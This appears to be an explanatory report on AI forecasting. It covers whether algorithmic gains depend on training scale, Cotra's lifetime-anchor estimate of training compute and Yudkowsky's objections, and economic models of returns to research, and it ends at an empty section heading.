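The experiments directly measured the growth in the Transformer's gain between 10^15 and 3 × 10^16 FLOP, but the gain of 3,360 is an extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, the experiments in the paper's first version used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, with the LSTM runs all below 10^17. The largest runs of 2023 are about four orders of magnitude above the top of that range, and the figure for 2025 is more than five above it. The slopes might change over such a distance.

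Gundlach and colleagues tested how much an error in the slopes would matter. They changed the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the losses at 10^16 FLOP to their measured values. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without fixing the losses anywhere in the measured range, the total ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. In every case, the Transformer and Chinchilla rebalancing accounted for most of the gain, so the split between the inventions is less sensitive to errors in the slopes than the total is.

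The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have published very little on scaling LSTMs. When the team turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings for larger LSTMs could therefore narrow the gap. The team also tried a two-layer LSTM, but it performed worse than the one-layer version at every size.

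Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier studies that give some independent support. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs in models of speech. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found no difference in slope between the LSTM and a related design, and Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference among several designs, including a mixture of LSTM and Transformer. A new design may well change the slope, but only rarely.

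Mixture of experts may be another improvement whose gain grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assumed a constant gain of up to twofold. Forethought points to two studies that found larger gains that grow with compute. *Towards Greater Leverage* estimates a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts* estimates a twentyfold gain at 10^20. The studies disagree widely on the size of the gain, but if either is roughly right, even more of past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues estimated.

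Data is a bigger omission, because all the experiments used the same text collection. Better data might change the slope in either direction. Sorscher and colleagues (2022), whom Gundlach and colleagues cite, found that error can fall faster than any power law if training examples are selected well. In contrast, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, claims that filtering helps small runs but that not filtering works best with enough compute. If so, the twelvefold gain from better text reported in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* probably overstates the gain for commercial models.

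Recent progress fits the scale-dependent account less well. If old inventions yield further gains mainly because training runs keep growing, models should improve slowly when training compute grows slowly. Yet models kept improving in the year to February 2026 while training compute grew little, so Ho favoured better data as the explanation in the Epoch AI review. Post-training is another possible explanation, and the experiments leave it out too. Scale-dependent gains probably explain a large part of the progress up to 2023, but there is much less reason to think they explain later progress.

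### What happens if compute stops growing?

Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show what scale dependence could do to a forecast. The usual model multiplies algorithmic efficiency A by training compute T to get capability C:

C = A · T

With T fixed, every improvement in A raises C in proportion. Their alternative takes scale dependence to an extreme:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. Once A reaches T, there is too little compute to use further improvements, and capability stays at T². Suppose compute is fixed at 100 units, and A starts at 10 and triples each year.

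| Year | A | C in the usual model | C in the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

The two models agree for the first two years, so early data could not be used to tell them apart. After that, research in the second model continues at the same pace but has no effect on capability. If someone then doubled the compute to 200, the second model would give 200 × 200 = 40,000, a fourfold jump. The extra compute directly accounts for one doubling, and the other would look like a sudden algorithmic advance, even though the algorithms were already available.

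The same problem affects historical estimates. Researchers usually infer algorithmic efficiency by dividing capability by compute. In the second model, that ratio equals the smaller of A and T. Once algorithms are ahead of the available compute, the ratio equals T, so researchers would be measuring growth in compute as algorithmic progress.

Cunningham and colleagues say that the evidence from Gundlach and colleagues conclusively refutes the usual model. This is fair for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, where the gain grew within the measured range, but too strong for all algorithmic progress, given the extrapolation. The evidence also doesn't imply a hard limit on algorithmic progress. A method with a steeper slope still helps when compute is fixed, though less than it would in a larger run, and someone could still find another such method.

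Cunningham and colleagues also raise an objection to their own model. Researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing, and so had little reason to look for methods that would help only if growth stopped. If compute stopped growing, or if someone told an AI system to improve itself on fixed hardware, the search would shift towards methods that make better use of small runs. Academic laboratories already do some of this work because they cannot afford large runs. Economists call this kind of response directed technical change.

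Some evidence supports the reply. The training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss has fallen 700-fold since 2019, far more than the 1.33-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured between the Retro and modern Transformers. Part of the fall may come from better data, and GPT-2 was much larger than their models, but small runs have still had room for large improvements. It is harder to know whether similar improvements exist for abilities that no model has yet reached. In the Epoch AI review, Ho guesses that big gains at constant compute are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found more of them already.

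People also disagree about whether researchers need large runs to discover the methods that work best in them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* argued that they do. It observed that the Chinese company DeepSeek made strong models with limited hardware, but that its most effective innovations work best at scale. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that researchers first developed the three largest advances the article identified at tiny scale. The objection is a good one, because researchers can invent a method using little compute even if it helps mainly in large runs. But if the method's advantage is tiny in a small test, as with method B above, they may discard it unless they compare slopes as well as losses.

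Forethought argues that scale dependence could also raise expectations of future progress. Larger runs may make it worthwhile to use whole groups of methods that nobody can evaluate today, and past rates of progress are a poor guide to how many such methods there are. Larger runs also make good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had invented the Transformer in 2017, even a poor version of it would stand out in 2026, because it might still beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version.

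This would matter for attempts to control the pace of AI. A legal cap on the size of training runs would stay effective for longer than the usual yearly rates of algorithmic progress suggest, since fewer gains would be available under the cap. Holding back algorithms while letting compute grow would be less effective, because each increase in compute would make the missing methods more valuable and more obvious. Both conclusions assume that future inventions, like the Transformer, help more at larger scales.

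### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have spent much more compute on reinforcement learning and inference, which the classic scaling laws leave out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. Inference is the computation a model performs while it answers, and it grows when the model reasons at length. Either could follow a new scaling law, with a different slope or formula from the one for pre-training.

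The roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning models is a gain at one scale, so it is compatible with both a sideways shift and a steeper slope. To distinguish them, researchers would have to apply the same reinforcement learning to models of several sizes and count the compute for every stage. Cunningham and colleagues report that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. A study by Khatri and colleagues (2025) is a partial exception. Epoch AI cites it as showing that better reinforcement-learning algorithms change the slope of the training curves. These curves track improvement as reinforcement learning continues, so a steeper one does not by itself show that larger models benefit more.

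Scale should matter in theory, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. In 64 tries, a model that solves a problem once in 10 attempts will have about six successes to learn from, while a model that solves it once in 100,000 will almost always have none. The same procedure could therefore be useless for a weak model and very effective for a stronger one. Forethought notes several studies in which reinforcement learning on small models levelled off far lower than on larger models with longer training. Its author thinks the gains probably depend strongly on scale, but calls the evidence inconclusive.

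Measuring this properly would be hard even for a laboratory with enough compute. Reinforcement learning comes after the choice of data, pre-training and mid-training, and any of these could change how well it works. Also, its main benefit may be that models get better at tasks unlike the ones they trained on, and researchers have no agreed way to measure that.

Overall scores do not yet show a break. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the ECI has risen in close to a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, over many orders of magnitude. A new regime should eventually bend that line, but public data on training compute has been scarce since 2024, the period when a bend would have appeared.

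For inference, the available estimates describe how much of it can substitute for training compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson to estimate how much extra inference can substitute for a more capable model. Combined with their estimate of how the ECI responds to training compute, this implies that a tenfold increase in training compute is equivalent to a 9- to 90-fold increase in inference compute. The range is wide because the calculation combines separate studies of different tasks and models. The underlying estimates also predate reasoning models, which are trained to use long answers well, so the ratio could be quite different today.

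More inference also seems to have limits on at least one kind of research problem. In METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), which Cunningham and colleagues summarise, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, but it looks very different from the long straight lines of pre-training, so it would be risky to assume that gains from longer reasoning follow the same law.

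## Could AI be trained with about as much computation as a human lifetime of learning?

A human brain performs roughly 10^24 FLOP between birth and the age of 32, and developers have already used several hundred times as much to train a single AI model. According to the lifetime-anchor hypothesis, an amount of computation within a modest factor of the brain's total is enough to train transformative AI, which is AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution. Cotra, who worked the idea out in detail, gave it a probability of 5%. The usual reductions in training computation would not be enough to make it true, because AI models need far more examples than a person does to learn a similar skill.

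### A billion seconds of brain activity

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, set out six hypotheses about how much compute a developer would need with the methods of 2020, each starting from a biological quantity. For the lifetime anchor she assumed that the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, and that an intelligent person takes a billion seconds (about 32 years) to grow from an infant to peak productivity:

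10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This is only about ten times the compute used in the largest training run of 2019, which produced AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II.

The brain's speed is much more uncertain than the number of seconds. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, cites two earlier estimates. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina to estimate 10^13 operations per second in 1988, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated 2 × 10^16 in 2001. If these operations count as FLOP, a lifetime comes to between 10^22 FLOP, which is less than AlphaStar used, and 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

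Cotra did not expect engineers to match the brain. In her other estimates she assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computing speed, but for the lifetime anchor she thought a tenfold allowance was too small, for four reasons:

- Existing models already needed much more experience than a person gets. A human would take about 100 lifetimes to read the 300 billion tokens of text behind GPT-3. OpenAI Five, which played the game Dota 2, needed 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar needed 10,000. None of these models was close to transformative.
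- A larger model costs more to run on each piece of data and also needs more data. In Cotra's main estimates, a model ten times larger therefore takes nearly a hundred times more compute to train.
- Human technology compares worse with nature on the cost of making things than on the cost of running them. Paul Christiano, one of her technical advisers, had briefly compared devices with their natural counterparts. The devices tended to use 10 to 1,000 times more energy, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make. Cotra thought that a lifetime of computation was more like the cost of making a mind.
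- Babies may be born with a head start, such as a sense of what faces look like or how objects behave. Researchers would have to find out how to build this in, or the model would have to spend extra compute learning it.

She "somewhat arbitrarily" chose a median of about 1,000 times the lifetime figure, or 10^27 FLOP. The distribution is extremely wide, with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a long tail of higher values.

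In *Open Thread 422* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander passed on a reader's objection to Cotra's comparisons of technology with nature, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. The reader, David Schneider-Joseph, argued that most of these comparisons have little to do with the machine-learning methods of 2020 and would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. This applies to the third reason above but not to the first, which depends on the models of 2019 and 2020. The objection is a problem for anyone who dates the estimate to 2020 and then subtracts the algorithmic progress made since.

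### Why this would need a different scaling law

Cotra's main estimates instead assumed a neural network roughly the size of a human brain that learns as efficiently as the scaling laws of the time implied. The network would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters and use about 10^16 FLOP for each second of experience. The median training requirement was about 10^31 FLOP if the model could learn from very short tasks, and up to 10^38 FLOP if it needed tasks lasting months or years.

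The rule that Hoffmann and colleagues published later gives almost the same figure for short tasks. They trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 3 × 10^14 parameters needs 6 × 10^15 tokens. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or 1.1 × 10^31 FLOP in total.

Even after the thousandfold adjustment, the lifetime anchor allows only a ten-thousandth of this. With 10^27 FLOP, a model that uses 10^16 FLOP per second of experience can be trained on 10^11 seconds, or about 100 lifetimes. That is one second of experience for every 3,000 parameters. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which would take a person about seven seconds to read, so it had roughly 20,000 times more experience per parameter than this model would.

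In principle, ordinary algorithmic progress of threefold a year could also close a 10,000-fold gap in a little over eight years. But Cotra was asking what researchers could do with the knowledge of 2020 and two to five years of work. The hypothesis could hold on those terms only if a transformative model were much smaller than a brain, or if large models needed much less data than the scaling laws imply, and she considered both possibilities.

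**A small model could be trained on short tasks.** It might need only 10^11 or 10^12 FLOP per second of experience and a similar number of parameters. It would also need a short effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change made the model better or worse. If each data point lasts 1 to 10 seconds and the model needs ten data points per parameter, training takes between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP.

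Cotra thought a model this small was quite unlikely to be enough, because it would have to do the work with between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain's computing speed, and human technology is usually less efficient than nature. She thought training on short tasks was somewhat unlikely to be enough, because transformative work may depend on abilities that evolution selected for over whole lifetimes, such as learning new skills quickly.

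Developers have since explored much of this route. At human reading speed, Chinchilla uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per second, in the middle of Cotra's range. Its developers trained it mainly to predict the next token, which is about as short as a task can be. Chinchilla was not transformative, but later models have done better on long tasks than training on such a short one might suggest. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, notes that by METR's measurements AI had progressed to tasks that take people hours and was close to tasks that take a full day.

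METR's time horizon measurements suggest that skills learned on short tasks carry over to longer ones, which makes Cotra's doubt about short tasks look weaker than it did in 2020. This evidence is imperfect, because METR's time horizon differs from Cotra's effective horizon and recent models also practise on longer problems during reinforcement learning. Her doubt about size is harder to judge, because companies rarely disclose how large their best models are.

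A large model, with perhaps as many as 10^15 parameters, might need far less data than the trend predicts, perhaps because researchers build in some of what babies are born with. Cotra thought this unlikely too. She saw no reason for transformative tasks to need less data than other tasks, and knew of no plausible way to improve data efficiency dramatically in a few years.

### Cotra's case against the hypothesis

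If the lifetime anchor were right, there would be a substantial chance that someone could have trained transformative AI in 2019 with less compute than AlphaStar used, and a large chance that $30 million to $1 billion would have been enough. AlphaStar cost only about $1 million to train, and many companies could have afforded much more. None had trained transformative AI, which Cotra took as major evidence against the hypothesis.

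To account for this evidence, she gave requirements below 10^23 FLOP almost zero probability, reduced the probability of those between 10^23 and 10^27 by less as the requirement rose, and left those above 10^27 unchanged. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, more than it removed from any other hypothesis.

The cut probably also explains why Epoch AI's summary of the report gives about 10^27 FLOP when it derives the lifetime anchor but a median of about 10^28 when it states the result. Removing 30% of the probability from the low end makes the old 65th percentile the new median, and in a distribution this wide, that is at least ten times the old median.

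Cotra made a related argument against the lifetime anchor, based on market prices. If a few hundred million dollars could buy transformative AI, investors were valuing AI companies and researchers far too low. This argument is somewhat weaker now, because the giant data centres that Alexander describes companies building since then suggest that investors in 2020 did underestimate AI, whether or not the lifetime anchor is right.

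The hypothesis also implies an unusually abrupt change. The yearly economic value of machine learning would jump from hundreds of billions of dollars to hundreds of trillions, and world economic growth would jump from about 3% a year to about 30%, without passing through the rates in between. Cotra accepted that technological progress is not always continuous, but she would still have expected AI to add much more to the economy in 2020 if the jump were that close.

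She gave this hypothesis a final weight of 5%, the lowest of the six. Elsewhere in the report, she wrote that some of her technical advisers would have given more weight to the hypotheses that required less computation.

### Do models need more data than a child?

The lifetime anchor is about computation, but its plausibility depends heavily on sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A person who read three words a second nonstop for 32 years would read about 3 billion words. Real children take in far fewer, about 100 million by age 18 if they hear 15,000 words a day.

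| Learner | Words or tokens | Total FLOP | FLOP per word or token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child up to 18, at 15,000 words a day | 10^8 | 6 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^15 |
| Non-stop reader for 32 years | 3 × 10^9 | 10^24 | 3 × 10^14 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^12 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^11 |

The figures for people assume Cotra's 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. On that assumption, training Chinchilla took about as much computation as an eighteen-year-old's brain has used, but Chinchilla saw 14,000 times more text. AI developers therefore reached the compute of a human lifetime years ago, but with a model that is much smaller than a brain and uses far less computation on each word.

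The comparison is unfair to the models in some ways. Children also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions to what they do, and the brain spends much of its computation on things other than language. Chinchilla was also trained on text covering far more subjects than anyone could study. But even with a generous allowance for these differences, children would still need much less language than the models.

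A bigger model would not close the gap under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, because the formula's penalty for limited data does not depend on model size. With their constants, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of at least about 4.05 if trained on 100 million tokens and 2.60 if trained on 3 billion, compared with a predicted 1.94 for Chinchilla. This calculation extrapolates well beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and it leaves out any gain from training on the same text many times. But it shows why matching a child's sample efficiency would require a different scaling law, not just more compute.

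Recent gains have been far smaller than this. In the experiment with public training recipes and text collections, switching from the 2019 versions to the 2025 versions of both cut the compute needed about 15-fold. Even if all of that saving had come from using less text, it would be small next to a factor of 14,000.

Developers have had little reason to make models learn more from each token, though. As long as they could collect more text cheaply, using more of it was the easiest way to improve a model, and the Chinchilla rule encouraged them to use more text per parameter than GPT-3 had. If new text runs short while compute keeps growing, research will probably shift towards methods that learn more from the same text. Past progress may therefore understate what is possible.

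People also disagree about how much of a child's efficiency comes from evolution. Several of Cotra's other estimates are based on the idea that fast learning took evolution a very long time to produce, and that developers might need a great deal of computation to find it again. If so, the lifetime anchor leaves out the part that takes the most computation. But evolution passes on little information, since the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. A developer who knew the right starting point could in principle write it down with little computation, but nobody knows how much it would take to find it.

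If pre-training provides some of what evolution provided for humans, the fair comparison for a child's learning is what a model learns after pre-training from a small amount of new experience, not the whole training run.

### Does biology set a limit on algorithms?

Yudkowsky objects to any estimate of AI's computing needs based on biology. In his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a given level of knowledge requires. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first, and he thinks not knowing either of the others is enough to ruin the forecast. The brain is a single data point, and it came from a process very unlike engineering.

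He compares the argument to one about energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently. The analogy is a good argument against treating a biological figure as a central estimate, but a weaker one against Cotra's first reason for adjusting the figure upwards, which was based on how much data AI models actually needed.

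Yudkowsky is also confident that the brain is far from the most efficient possible design. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain has to compensate by doing an enormous number of things at once. A fast chip can reproduce parallel work one step at a time, but slow parallel parts cannot in general reproduce a long chain of steps. Neurons are also noisy, and he estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less energy-efficient than the physical limit for its temperature. He doubts that the brain's "software" reaches even 1% of the theoretical maximum.

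These points support the claim that a mind could run on less computation than a brain. They are weaker evidence about how much computation it would take to train one. For example, we can't infer much from a neuron's energy use about how many examples a good learning method needs.

Yudkowsky's argument about training bears most directly on the lifetime anchor. As Alexander summarised it in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 essay on the dispute, Yudkowsky argues that Moravec's forecast failed because it counted the computation needed to run a mind and ignored the computation needed to train it. He places the right anchor for training somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a human childhood, in which an intelligent learner gets as much as it can out of limited experience. He expects new paradigms in AI to move training closer to the childhood end, reducing the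 computation it needs.

On this view, researchers will make progress by finding a new procedure that uses computation differently, rather than by running today's procedure with less computation, so a yearly halving of the compute requirement is the wrong description. Yudkowsky checked Cotra's rate, a halving every two to three years, against the past and found it implied that developers could have matched GPT-2 using methods from before 2017 and only about twice the compute. He thought this plainly wrong. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him, since they found that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM reached 29-fold even in tiny runs.

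Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had not assumed that deep learning would last. He read her estimates as a soft upper limit on when transformative AI would arrive. He argued that by the time a developer could afford to build it by brute force, somebody would have done so that way or more cheaply, so a new paradigm would only bring the date forward. He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he would not bet on software more than 100 times as efficient as the brain.

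Yudkowsky had anticipated the upper-limit argument. It holds only if the brute-force route works, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT-style model would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender.

The upper-limit argument is stronger for Cotra's brain-sized networks than for the lifetime anchor. She could describe a way to train the networks, however much computation it took, by building a huge model and giving it as much data as the scaling laws imply it needs. There is no such method for the lifetime anchor. A growing child shows that a brain with the right starting point can learn with this little computation, but an engineer without that starting point might need more.

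So far there has been no change of the kind Yudkowsky described. Alexander concluded in February 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that no new paradigm had appeared. The biggest change he found was the move to longer reasoning around 2024, which he thought was too small to count. Reinforcement learning, which has taken a growing share of compute since then, is arguably closer to evolution's trial and error than to a child's learning. But Yudkowsky's prediction had no deadline, and he thought human-level AI might use known methods if it came as early as 2025.

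### Checking the hypothesis against recent training runs

Cotra also projected that the lifetime anchor's requirement would fall from a median of about 10^28 FLOP in 2020, halving every 3.5 years, with total improvement capped at about two orders of magnitude, or 10^26 FLOP by 2100. This was the slowest of her six schedules. She began with the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown measured for image recognition, then assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative task that no model can yet do.

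Her floor of 10^26 is 100 times the lifetime figure. She therefore assumed that engineers would not match the brain's training efficiency this century, even if the lifetime anchor was correct. Yudkowsky's argument implies there is no reason to put a floor there.

On this schedule the requirement falls by a factor of 2.7 between 2020 and 2025, to 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs of 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10^26, about a seventh of that. The result changes with fairly small changes in the assumptions:

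| Median in 2020 | Yearly fall | Median in 2025 | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 1.22-fold (Cotra) | 3.7 × 10^27 | 7 times as much |
| 10^28 | 1.7-fold (image recognition) | 7 × 10^26 | 1.4 times as much |
| 10^28 | 3-fold | 10^26 (the floor) | a fifth as much |
| 10^27 | 1.22-fold (Cotra) | 3.7 × 10^26 | three-quarters as much |

Alexander uses Epoch AI's figure of 3-fold a year for the actual rate. At that rate, the requirement would have fallen to the floor early in 2024, and without a floor it would have fallen to 4 × 10^25 FLOP by 2025. At any rate above about 1.8-fold a year, the median requirement for 2025 is less than the compute used to train Grok 4. Even at Cotra's own rate, the largest training run would reach the requirement around the end of 2026 if training compute kept growing 3.6-fold a year.

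Grok 4 did not transform the world, but that isn't enough to reject the hypothesis, even at the faster rates. Nor can we safely conclude that the hypothesis is untested at Cotra's rate.

Passing the median of such a wide distribution is only weak evidence against the hypothesis. If the hypothesis started with a probability of 5% and the 2025 runs ruled out the lower half of its distribution, its probability would fall to about 2.6%, assuming the runs ruled out no part of the other hypotheses. The remaining upper half extends over many orders of magnitude.

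The threefold rate may also be the wrong one to apply. It was estimated largely from how well language models predict text, over a period that includes the switch to the Transformer. Developers in 2020 already had the Transformer, so they could not repeat that part of the gain. If the gains since then came mostly from better training text, they may not apply equally to a task that people learn mainly by doing.

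Cotra's estimates assume that developers have the right data and training environments as well as enough compute. If a large run falls short, it shows that one mix of data and methods failed, but another mix might have worked with the same compute. This makes the lifetime hypothesis hard to refute, since its defenders can always say that the right method is still missing. Finding that the requirement exceeds the largest runs would not confirm the hypothesis either, because all the hypotheses that require more compute also predict that today's runs are too small.

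Researchers could test the two routes directly. They could measure how much new experience models of different sizes need to learn an unfamiliar job, and whether that amount falls quickly as models grow. They could also measure how much a model of fixed size improves on long tasks when trained mostly on short ones.

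## Does adding researchers speed up algorithmic progress?

Hiring more researchers speeds up algorithmic progress, but the standard economic model of research predicts that a single round of hiring does so only temporarily. For progress to stay faster, the workforce has to keep growing faster too. Laboratories cannot sustain this for long by hiring people, since one with 1,000 staff that tripled its workforce every year would need 59 million people after ten years. AI systems able to do research might sustain that growth, because developers can run many copies of them. Estimates of how much progress the extra labour would bring differ widely, mainly because laboratories have added staff and computers at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

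### The Jones model

Studies of the returns to research usually start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. For algorithms it reads

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

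g = L^λ / A^β

The fraction's numerator is the contribution of labour, and its denominator is the difficulty of finding further improvements, which depends on how many have already been found.

- **λ (lambda) describes duplicated effort.** If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
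- **β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find.** If β is 0, a team of fixed size can improve efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If it is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that team's growth rate by 29%. A negative β would mean that each discovery makes the next one easier.

Suppose labour grows at a steady rate n, and efficiency at a steady rate g. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction have to grow equally fast. The top grows at λn and the bottom at βg, so

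g = (λ/β) · n

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, which must be above 1 for progress to feed on itself in the simplest case. In the model, efficiency growth tends towards the steady rate. If efficiency grows faster than that, difficulty rises too quickly for the growth in labour to offset, and progress slows. If it grows more slowly, the growth in labour more than offsets the rising difficulty, and progress speeds up.

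A researcher can therefore estimate the returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho call this the naive method in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to fit the Jones model. They consider it good enough for rough estimates but warn that it can mislead when λ is small.

### One doubling of staff, or many

Three hypothetical laboratories have λ and β both at 0.5, so the returns to research are 1. Each starts at a pace that would double efficiency in a year. The first keeps its staff constant, the second doubles it once at the start, and the third increases it smoothly, doubling it every year. The table shows the factor by which efficiency improves each year.

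| Year | Constant staff | One doubling | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 2.22 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 1.44 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 1.36 | 2 |

The second laboratory progresses 41% faster when it first hires, but it also uses up the easier ideas sooner. By the fifth year, its efficiency is growing only slightly faster than the first laboratory's. Its total gain after five years is still larger, at 12-fold compared with 7.5-fold, and in the long run its efficiency approaches twice that of the first. A single expansion therefore brings a forecast date forward but does not permanently change the rate of progress.

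After five years, the third laboratory has 32 times its original staff and needs all of them to keep up its initial pace. If steady progress so far depended on a fast-growing workforce, it would slow down once hiring did, and extrapolating the historical rate would overestimate future progress. With returns of 1, if staff growth fell from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, algorithmic progress would eventually fall to 1.2-fold a year as well.

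### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best evidence that β is above zero comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas stayed equally easy to find, this ratio would stay constant.

Research productivity fell in almost every area studied. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms sampled, although the data on firms were weaker.

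"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the effective number of researchers in the US economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of this fall comes from the increase in researchers, which did not produce faster economic growth.

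Some economists had objected that figures for a whole economy could be misleading. A growing economy makes more kinds of product, so the number of researchers working on each one might stay the same even as the total rises. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied single technologies, and found the same decline. In a review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy found considerable agreement that constant research effort does not produce constant progress on this kind of measure.

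Returns to research can be above 1 even when ideas are getting harder to find. Chip density grew by about 35% a year, while the number of researchers needed to sustain that growth rose by only about 6.8% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of about 5. The same calculation for the US economy, where research effort grew by 4.3% a year, gives returns below 0.5, even with a generous estimate of 2% for annual productivity growth. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but each new idea was worth far more in chips.

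### Returns to research in software

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, lists central estimates that Epoch AI made for several kinds of software by fitting the Jones model:

| Type of software | Returns to research |
|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
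| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data needed | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Forethought gives the most weight to image recognition because it is closest to frontier AI. The estimate of returns is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, so returns are probably above 1, but there is a fair chance they are below it.

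The true uncertainty is larger, because the range assumes that the number of researchers in the field is the right measure of effort. Erdil and colleagues explain that this is hard to know, because progress in chess engines, for example, could depend on the few people who work on the best engines or on everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow group usually grows much faster, because it starts from a smaller base, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of returns. Progress also depends on ideas from neighbouring fields. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, became much more efficient in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

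Erdil and colleagues also propose that any measure of effort should, at a minimum, predict progress better than a model in which λ is zero and researchers have no effect. Often, none of the available measures passed this test. Nobody takes this as evidence that research is useless, but it does show that a short, noisy record of progress provides little information about λ and β separately.

For language models, Cunningham and colleagues used the naive method. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, following Ho and colleagues (2024), and that research effort does too, which gives returns of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They calculated the growth in effort by averaging the growth in labour and computing, weighted by how much laboratories spend on each. For labour, they cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. For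 computing, they cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year in the world's stock of AI chips.

This estimate depends on two uncertain growth rates. With the same growth in effort, the implied returns would be 2.1 if efficiency improved tenfold a year, as Ho guessed in the Epoch AI review, and 0.6 if it only doubled. Staff counts are also a poor measure of research labour, because they include people who do no research and count a new graduate the same as a leading scientist. Cunningham and colleagues add that the growth in effort may have jumped recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months.

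Forethought estimates a higher range of about 1 to 4. It starts from the estimate for image recognition and raises it to account for two things that training efficiency leaves out. Gains from post-training and from methods that let models think faster might double the returns, and new capabilities might double them again. Eth and Davidson then lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world in which computing hardware stops growing. These adjustments are informed guesses, and together they are larger than the gap between the original estimate and 1.

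### Was it the staff or the computers?

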